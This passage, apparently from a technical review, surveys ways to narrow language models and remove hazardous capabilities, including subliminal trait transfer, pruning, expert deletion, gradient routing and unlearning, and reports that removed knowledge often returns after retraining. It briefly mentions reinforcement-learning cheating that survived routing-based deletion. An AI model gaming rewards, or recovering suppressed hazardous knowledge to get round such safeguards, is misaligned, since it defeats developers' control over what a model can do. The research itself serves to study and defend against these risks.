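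The student already had some ability to count letters, so the training may only have elicited that ability. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill no model could have learned in pretraining, which was predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs after training. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained only on text the teacher had written explained none of it. Distillation usually uses the probabilities, which evidently carry far more information about the skill than the text does.

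The need for a shared starting point is now in dispute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that animal preferences could spread between small models with different starting parameters, different training data and even different designs. With lists of numbers, the effect was much weaker when the models differed. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, and the typical gap between students and their own controls was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, and the typical gap was 0.8 points. When students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities directly, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. However, much of the transfer in that case came through the probabilities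 of animal names, which did not appear in the training text.

Experiments on larger models have produced more negative results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, and weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt changed. Tang, Anand and Paulo did produce the effect with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

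To lower the risk, a developer can start the student from random parameters or an unrelated model and train it on the teacher's text instead of the teacher's probabilities. Both choices probably make the student learn the intended domain more slowly. Neither prevents the student from acquiring planning skill in the ordinary way, by training on thousands of good freight plans.

### Deciding which parts to delete

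To decide what to prune, Michaud and colleagues treat all the parameters going into and out of a neuron as one group, g, and give the group an ablation score:

s(g) = | average loss with g − average loss without g |

They calculate the averages on data from the chosen domain, then delete the groups with the lowest scores. If the loss on Python is 1.30 with a neuron and 1.31 without it, the neuron's score is 0.01. A neuron that didn't affect the loss would score zero and be among the first deleted.

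A large model has too many neurons to delete one at a time, so Michaud and colleagues estimate the scores from the gradient:

ŝ(g) = | Σᵢ θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ |

The sum covers every parameter θᵢ in the group, and ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss L changes with that parameter. A single gradient calculation is enough for all the groups.

Pruning is difficult when the model spreads each skill over many neurons. Michaud and colleagues therefore also tried further training with a group lasso penalty, which encourages the network to use fewer groups:

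loss = L + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers the parameters in one group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons each have a square root of 1, the square roots add up to 2. Putting the same total of squared parameters into one neuron and setting the other to zero reduces that sum to √2, about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The penalty also pushes a group toward zero with the same force however small the group becomes, so unhelpful neurons can reach exactly zero.

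This worked very well on networks that had learned two independent parity puzzles. As an earlier section described, deleting neurons often left traces of the ability to solve the unwanted puzzle, which a little retraining could restore. After 10,000 steps of group lasso training on the wanted puzzle alone, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons, and the ability to solve the other puzzle did not return at any level of pruning. But these networks were tiny, and planning for freight and planning for a glassworks are unlikely to be as independent as the two puzzles.

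### The digit and Python specialists

Michaud and colleagues then compared ways of making a specialist that recognises handwritten even digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of digits correctly. They measured how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy on even digits. Pruning, with or without group lasso, beat both distillation and training from scratch. Aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but distillation and training from scratch could not.

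The methods ranked in the same order for Python. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned Llama models described earlier predicted Python better than networks trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Group lasso made the Llama model easier to prune, but pruning and retraining without it seemed more efficient.

The distilled students began with random parameters, while the pruned models kept some of what Llama had learned in pretraining. Keeping it makes pruning efficient, but also gives us reason to doubt that pruning makes a model narrow.

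After retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the numbers in each token's list of activations. The carefully pruned model did better at first, but when retraining had brought its loss back to the original model's 1.3, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. Michaud and colleagues see no sign that the model keeps Python in a separate set of neurons, at least not one detectable with their scores. Those scores were estimates of the true ablation scores. They were reasonably accurate for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but almost useless for the lists of activations (0.05), so better scores might still reveal some separation.

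Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the digit and Python specialists outside their domains, so these results don't show that the specialists were narrow. The Python model may no longer be able to answer questions about Roman history, may still answer many of them, or may quickly regain the ability with further training. The success of random deletion suggests that most of the specialising happened in retraining, which can suppress abilities without removing them.

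### Deleting whole experts

Some newer pruning studies did test outside the domain. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with 256 experts per layer to make a programming specialist. Jha ran the model on data that was 70% programming, scored each expert by how strongly it contributed when the router used it, and deleted the half with the lowest scores.

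| Share of experts kept | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat | Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% |

With half its experts removed, the model did as well as before on this programming test but lost 4.5 points on another. Its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. These results are much better evidence of narrowing than a test on Python alone, but Jha did not report whether retraining on general text would quickly undo the damage.

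Random deletion failed badly here, unlike in the Llama experiment. This is probably because Michaud and colleagues retrained their models before comparing them, while Jha mostly did not. Whole experts are also much larger than neurons, so deleting the wrong one does more harm.

Jha also tried keeping the experts that mattered much more for programming than for general chat, which would be the natural way to make a narrow system. The more weight this difference had in choosing experts, the worse the model programmed. Many of the experts needed for programming are also needed for general text.

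*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, which removed only the experts important for a single domain. Without the mathematics experts, a model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 77.1% to 67.3%, while its programming and science scores changed by no more than two points. The removal was selective, but it left most of the model's mathematical ability in place.

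Even a heavily pruned model can keep abilities related to the one it was pruned for. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), a model pruned with data from four languages still translated well when tested on Russian, Mandarin and Spanish. Models pruned for translation out of English also remained good at translating into it. Similarly, a model pruned for freight planning might still be able to plan other kinds of transport, and perhaps meals.

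Perplexity on general chat doesn't show whether a model has kept the ability to split up a job, follow a handbook and recover from a failed step. In one of Jha's tests, a pruned model had better perplexity than the original, but its success rate on programming problems was 58 percentage points lower. A model could also become much worse at predicting conversation and still keep those abilities. A developer would have to test for them directly, before and after retraining.

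## Routing each domain's learning into removable parts of the network

Deleting an unwanted ability from a finished network is hard because the developer did not control where in the network it formed. A developer who controls pretraining can choose a part of the network for each restricted domain, direct that domain's learning into it, and later delete the part or switch it off. One training run can then produce several systems with different abilities.

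### One expert for each domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tried an early version of this idea by replacing each MLP block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each kind of training text, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. During training, a medical paper passed through only the medical experts. All eight kinds of text shared the attention heads and the lists of numbers that represent each token.

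The researchers then switched off the experts for one kind of text at a time and tested the model on that text. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5. Models trained without that kind of text averaged 30.6, so switching off the experts had about 83% of the effect of leaving the text out of training. For medical papers the figure was only 65%, presumably because the shared parts had learned some medicine too. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's domain.

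Another weakness is that the experts can't build on one another, so each has to learn ordinary English from its own share of the text. When Roland and colleagues tried the design on children's stories, with four small topics as separate domains, it reached a compute ratio of only 0.25 on the remaining stories. They attribute this to the lack of a block shared across all the stories.

### Masking the backward pass

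Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets every part of the network contribute to a prediction and controls only which parts learn from it. To find the gradient, a training program works backwards from the loss through each step of the calculation. Gradient routing adds a weight, α, to each step:

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here v is any number inside the network, and the sum covers every number u that the network calculates directly from v. ∂u/∂v is the rate at which u changes with v, and D(v) is the learning signal that reaches v. The signal starts at the loss with a value of 1. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the signal on that path. The developer can choose different values of α for each document, or even for each token, without changing the prediction itself.

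Suppose a network's output is y = 3g + 4s, where g is the activity of a general neuron and s is the activity of a neuron meant for virology. If D(y) is 0.5, ordinary training gives D(g) = 1.5 and D(s) = 2, so the parameters feeding each neuron change. When the network trains on a virology paper, the developer sets α to 0 on the path from g to y. This makes D(g) 0, so of the parameters feeding the two neurons, only those feeding the virology neuron change. The general neuron still contributes to the output, so the virology neuron only has to learn what the general one doesn't supply.

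Cloud and colleagues first tried this on the image-copying network from an earlier section, which compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers. They trained it on all ten digits, but routed the learning from digits 0 to 4 into 16 of the numbers and the learning from 5 to 9 into the other 16. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct every digit from only the 16 numbers meant for 5 to 9. It reproduced those digits well, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

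Leaving digits out of the training data had not achieved this, because a network trained on half the digits could still represent the rest. The routed network probably did better because it could encode the digits 0 to 4 elsewhere, and because a penalty on large values discouraged it from using all 32 numbers to encode every digit.

### Expand, route and ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues first add neurons with random parameters to some of the network's layers. They then train the whole network from scratch, routing chosen tokens in the forget set to the new neurons by reducing the step size for the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero. Finally, they ablate the new neurons and train the model briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

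One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When all these stories were labelled, filtering them out of the training data held up best against later training meant to restore what had been removed. After adjustment for the general damage routing did to the model, routing did no better than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on forget text. Combining routing with RMU worked better than using either alone.

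Routing removed the target domain better than filtering when some labels were missing. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that when only half of the tree stories had labels, routing raised the loss on tree stories by about 0.5, while filtering raised it by about 0.3. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. A commenter under the post argued that leading AI companies would care more about this damage than about the better removal.

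The 2024 version was rough when applied to a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words and word parts, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of training on web text and a short recovery test on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was therefore selective in the end, although a recovery test with only two documents is very weak.

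### Absorption

In the same experiment, the loss on biology was still 0.17 higher when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons must have learned more than those tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once some labelled examples have been routed to a chosen part of the network, the network tends to learn similar unlabelled examples there too.

The proposed explanation has three stages. First, the labelled examples create useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they improve the predictions. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the same thing.

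If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual language-model loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. Suppose an unlabelled paper contains the word "capsid" (the protein shell of a virus). If the model gives the word a probability of 0.1, the gradient has a size of 0.9. If the virology part has already raised the probability to 0.9, the gradient has a size of only 0.1, so the rest of the network learns much less from the word.

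Absorption can also extend to related concepts. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. DEMix showed no absorption in their tests. It runs only one expert per layer at a time, so a domain's expert can't contribute when the developer mistakenly sends that domain's text to another expert.

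### Selective gradient masking

In the example with y = 3g + 4s, the original masks keep the virology paper from changing the parameters that feed the general neuron, but it can still change the 3. The 3 is also a parameter, and no mask blocks its gradient, D(y) × g.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap with selective gradient masking. They calculate every gradient in the normal way, then set it to zero for each parameter outside the chosen part. They also train the rest of the network to work without that part:

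| Kind of text | Chosen part during prediction | Chosen part learns | Rest of the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | On | Yes | No |
| Labelled as retain | Off | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They labelled a random tenth of the non-biology articles as "retain" and left the rest unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

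After ablation, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Its main drawback was that it learned general subjects about 6% more slowly than an ordinary model.

Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

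| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Biology-only filter | 85 million |
| RMU | 13 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the routed model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up. The RMU model needed less than a tenth, which suggests that it had kept most of its biology knowledge. But routing was not clearly better than filtering. The routed model was slightly worse at general subjects than either filtered model, which could have slowed its recovery. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early to match its general ability, the later part of its recovery looked much like that of the model trained with the biology-only filter.

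A more direct test of absorption was to try removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the Spanish ability left after removal, divided by the amount left unlabelled. An ordinary model would need 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With a filter that missed the same stories, it would be 100%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are all tiny models. Spanish is also probably easier to separate than most subjects, because it has many words that English doesn't.

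Shilov and colleagues also found that Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the chosen part than elsewhere, even without masking. But *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies routing to cheating in reinforcement learning, reports no such clear separation in exploratory tests in toy environments. It also notes that attempts not flagged as cheating update both parts of the model, so useful skills may end up in the part the developer later deletes. In some cases, the cheating survived the deletion.

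### Several modules in one model

Roland and colleagues extended routing to several domains at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each MLP block consists of a large core and a small module for each restricted domain:

output = core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h)

Here h is the list of activations entering the block, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The attention heads and all other shared parameters count as part of the core during training.

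Two probabilities control what each part learns. On virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability called the auxiliary spread. On general text, the core always learns, and with a probability called the core robustness, a randomly chosen module is turned on and learns too.

Roland and colleagues varied the auxiliary spread in a small model trained on children's stories. The stories covered 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. These are the compute ratios:

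| | Core never learns from module topics | Core always learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Module topics, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Module topics, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Module topics, module off, after recovery training | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Isolating a domain more thoroughly makes the model worse at everything else, because the domain's text also contains general material, such as the ordinary English in stories about aliens. In the main test with scientific papers, the core learned from about half of the virology batches, although Anthropic's public summary describes it as frozen whenever the model trains on virology.

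Core robustness also needs a middle setting. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on such stories. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 by itself. In between, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a module on.

Each module can be on or off, so four modules give 2⁴, or 16, configurations from one training run. Filtering would need 16 runs to produce the same set. In a model with 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues turned on the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp together, and the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. This surprised them, because the model had never trained with all four modules on. A developer can also leave a module partly on. As the researchers raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's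 ability in that domain returned to its ordinary level while its performance on general text stayed the same.

They compared GRAM with three alternatives. One was filtering. Another was to train a model without the restricted domains and then train a separate LoRA adapter for each. The last was an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which makes a finished model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. These are the average compute ratios from the test on children's stories:

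| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, while a little recovery training almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. The adapters seem to have removed the topics best, but the model with adapters was also worse at general stories, which would lower its scores on any topic. The results were similar in the 800-million-parameter test, except that the adapters also matched GRAM on general text.

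A developer with complete labels could therefore reasonably choose adapters, which are simpler to add. GRAM has two advantages over adapters, which interfered with one another when Roland and colleagues turned all four on, and which need good labels. When half of the training data had no labels, models with adapters scored 0.85 on the domains they were supposed to lack, the same as filtered models, while GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM keeps every module on and trains the whole network on unlabelled text, so the virology module can still learn virology from it through absorption.

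GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at all seven model sizes Roland and colleagues tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so removal with GRAM also became more effective as the models grew. They ran the two largest sizes only once each and measured only how well the models predicted text. They don't know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would preserve the separation.

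AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Using GRAM would make training more complicated, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may want to avoid this.

### What remains after a topic is removed

One of the four module topics in the children's stories was a deadline or time limit. A filtered model trained without any of these stories scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM scored 0.61 with that module off. Both models therefore predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model trained with them from the start did after more than 60% of its training.

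In the sample stories, the models continued a prompt about a boy at a holiday celebration with ten minutes left before the big event. The ordinary model's continuation said that "time was running out, but he had a plan." In the filtered model's story, the boy and a friend baked snow cookies. In the story from GRAM with the module off, he chose his favourite firework and worried that it might explode. The characters in the last two stories still want things and act on them, but none of them is in a hurry.

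A model can learn grammar, character and the order of events from the other 44 topics. Filtering leaves those topics in the training data, and GRAM lets the core learn from them without restriction, so neither method removes what those topics teach. The difference between 0.65 and 0.61 is small, and GRAM was also slightly worse at general stories, so the difference doesn't suggest that GRAM is better at removing general skill.

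The same would apply to planning. Suppose a developer gives freight its own module but trains the core on recipes, repair manuals and detective novels. The core can learn to plan from those, and switching off the freight module would mainly remove what is specific to freight, such as the rules for loading a truck. The compute ratio averages over easy and hard words, so a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of any particular skill remains. But it does show that a removal can succeed, in the sense of matching a model that never saw the topic, and still leave a great deal of general ability in place.

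### Millions of sources

GRAM needs a module for every domain, which is manageable for a few broad subjects. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divided the training data much more finely, treating each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each MLP block in their model had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determined a fixed random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and only those and the shared neurons were active when the model processed that article. To remove an article, they stopped using its set of neurons.

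Two articles have about one of their 100 pool neurons in common on average, since 100 × 100 / 8,000 is 1.25. The shared neurons learn from every article, but updates from millions of other articles interfere with what they learn from any one. An article's own pool neurons suffer much less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first. As with absorption, the shared neurons then have little error left to correct.

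When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only there and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. In another model, they treated the Harry Potter books as one source. With that source turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. An ordinary model that had gone through unlearning relearned them within ten steps.

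This method is a good way to remove a book or someone's personal information but a poor way to remove a skill, because it is designed to keep whatever several sources have in common. A developer also has to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues describe handling removal requests that don't match those definitions as an open problem.

*EMO* (2026) describes a way to train a mixture-of-experts model without defining domains. The router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. Most documents stick to one subject, so groups of experts come to specialise. The aim is to let a developer use a small group alone for one kind of work. However, the developer doesn't set the boundaries between the groups' subjects.

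### Moving knowledge that a model already has

All of these methods have to start at the beginning of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts routing to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In each layer, the method finds the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies them to make new experts and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text then updates only the new experts, while the model has to process general text without them. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere.

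In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on a broad knowledge test by less than 3 points. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts of the network that this training never changed. The researchers therefore lightly apply RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, as a last step, so deleting experts accounts for only part of the removal.

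Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of standard training data. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated only with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But the researchers restored the new experts for this training and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge as it returned. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The result is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before release, but it is weak evidence about what an outsider could recover.

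### Settings, labels and entanglement

A developer can get many more settings wrong with routing than with filtering. Cloud and colleagues found that results depended on which text they routed, which part of the network they routed it to and how strongly they masked the rest. In GRAM, even the method of combining batches before each update mattered. One method mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates. When Roland and colleagues kept the gradients separate in a 200-million-parameter model, its compute ratio on the retained domains rose from 0.75 to 1.11, while its score on removed domains barely changed. In the comparison of seven sizes, they kept the gradients separate only for the 5-billion-parameter version of GRAM, which probably explains its unexpectedly high score on retained virology.

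Restricted knowledge could also spread to earlier layers. A commenter on the forum post suggested that the learning signal would pass backwards through the chosen part and train the layers before it. That could happen in the 2024 version, which masked only some layers. Selective gradient masking prevents it for labelled text by stopping all parameters outside that part from learning. GRAM allows some of this learning to keep the core capable.

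Routing tolerates missing labels but still needs enough correct ones to start absorption. The forum post proposes that people who write dangerous documents add a standard marker for each kind of hazard, so that developers can route the text without classifying it. This would help with laboratory manuals and code for cyberattacks, whose authors may be willing to mark them, but it is unrealistic to expect authors to mark every passage that contains a plan.

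Labels can't solve entanglement, where two capabilities depend on the same computation. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested how much entanglement matters in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six Wikipedia models like the one from which Shilov and colleagues removed biology, but varied the share of training that used selective gradient masking from none to all. More masking made the models' activations on biology more distinct from their activations on other subjects.

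They then left the biology part in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model. Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much ability in other subjects as the ordinary model did for the same loss of biology. Under the third, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Masking may have changed the models in other ways, but the experiment suggests that routing can reduce entanglement as well as control where knowledge is stored.

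Routing probably can't remove entanglement altogether. Cloud and colleagues hope that it could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, for example by separating the knowledge needed for biological weapons from the rest of biology. Roland and colleagues warn that where restricted and wanted capabilities overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Suppose designing a vaccine and designing a virus use the same computation. If that computation is in the core, it remains available after the virology module is deleted. If it is in the module, deleting the module also removes the ability to design vaccines.

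## Removing a capability after training

Filtering and most kinds of routing have to begin before pretraining, so they can't help a developer who finds an unwanted capability in a finished model. Unlearning modifies the finished model, usually through a short round of fine-tuning that worsens its performance on the forget set while preserving its performance on the retain set. A hundred steps may be enough, so unlearning would narrow a model with the least compute of any method if the capability did not return.

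### How unlearning changes a model

Gradient difference is ordinary training with the sign reversed for forget data:

loss = −L_forget + L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the model's usual losses on the two sets. Training lowers the total, which makes the model worse at predicting forget text while keeping it good at predicting the rest. But nothing limits how far training can raise L_forget. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and then tried to remove the Korean. Gradient difference raised its loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, whereas a model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5. The model had learned to avoid the right tokens, which is different from not knowing them. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a related method, also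 penalises a model for predicting the forget data well.

MaxEnt's forget term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, so it reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability. In the same experiment, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean to 12.4 and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99.

RMU, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the activations inside the model instead of its outputs. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its objective, which in simplified notation is

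loss = Σ ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

The first sum covers the tokens t in the forget text, and the second covers the tokens in the retain text. h(t) is the original model's list of activations at a chosen layer, and h′(t) is the updated model's. u is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how much weight the retain text gets.

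Suppose the layer had only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). If the activations on a virology token start at (2, −1), that token adds 4² + 9² = 97 to the loss, and training pushes its activations towards (6, 8). If this also shifts an ordinary token's activations from (1, 3) to (1.5, 3), the second term adds 0.25α. After enough training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every virology token.

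None of these objectives requires the model to erase anything. The easiest way to satisfy them may be to recognise text from the forget set and respond badly to it. Lee and colleagues encountered a simple form of this problem when they tried to remove hazardous biology. Their methods reached a low loss, but the model could still answer the test questions. The researchers suspected that the methods had relied on incidental differences between the forget and retain documents, so they rewrote both sets as questions and answers.

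### Damage to neighbouring subjects

RMU's early results looked excellent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) and *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) report figures for Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter model. RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2% (guessing would score 25%). Zephyr's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Gradient difference lowered the cybersecurity score slightly further, to 26.2%, but also lowered the broad score to 48.6%.

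The broad average hides a large loss in one subject. The RMU model scored 25.9% on that test's virology questions, which the benchmark counts as knowledge to keep. The model had evidently lost ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind, or at least the ability to use it.

RMU also works poorly on some newer models. Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and retained knowledge into a score from 0 to 1, corrected for guessing. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 for a Mistral model but left it at 0.29 for a Llama model and 0.30 for a Qwen model. Their version of RMU compares the directions of the activations but not their lengths, and adjusts α during training. It did better than the original on three of the four models they tested, but the Llama model scored zero, which means that its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

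An RMU-like objective applied to toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one that acted on several layers at once reduced it by 6–24%. A method that hides facts well may therefore do little to change how a model writes, and there is no reason to assume it would do more to change how the model plans.

### Deeb and Roger's test for hidden facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether a model still contains facts after unlearning. It uses facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. Retraining on some facts couldn't teach the model the others, so if it answered the test questions correctly, it must still have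 contained the answers.

Their standard for real removal is strict. If a model has truly lost the founding date of the World Health Organization, then its parameters should not depend on whether the true answer is 1948 or 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so they measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

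The recovery rate was at least 88% for facts that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned in pretraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material.

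Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birth years for made-up people and then tried to remove this information. RMU again left most of it in place, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers removed nearly all of it. Their recovery rates were below 35%, and guessing alone gives at least 25%. Experiments that first teach a model facts and then remove them can therefore make unlearning look much better than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

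A model that had never learned the birth years also served as a control. After retraining on some of them, it scored only 31.2% on questions about others, so the retraining itself taught it very little about the birth years it was tested on.

Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as programming. Practising one programming problem helps with the next, so a tester can't divide the skill into independent pieces the way Deeb and Roger divided the facts. The tester needs an untrained control instead.

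### Later results on how long removal lasts

Most later work agrees with Deeb and Roger. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) removed paper abstracts and program code from a model with 6 billion parameters. One method cut its accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and retraining brought it back to about 77%. The retraining used the same abstracts and code, so some of the recovery could be new learning. When the researchers removed material many times in succession with large training steps, some of the damage became permanent, but the model also lost its other abilities. They found one case of forgetting that seemed both permanent and selective.

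The same problem occurs outside language models. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most changed the final decision but preserved the relevant features in the layers before it.

The format of the test questions also affects whether removal appears to work. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested capability removal with multiple-choice questions. When Feng and colleagues instead had models write answers to questions about hazardous subjects, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it.

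Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could miss facts that a model hides separately. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a method that does something similar by removing groups of facts in stages. In one experiment with three groups, retraining on the last group recovered almost none of the first (a recovery rate of 0.06, where 1 is full recovery), but retraining on the first group recovered all of the last. A tester who retrained only on the last group would have concluded that the removal had worked.

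*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the most hopeful evidence that unlearning can survive later fine-tuning. It compares 50 unlearning runs, each of which started gently and continued until it harmed the model's general performance. Later fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that occurred after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting that occurred before that. This may be because fine-tuning quickly repairs general damage, which also restores whatever the model forgot only because of that damage.

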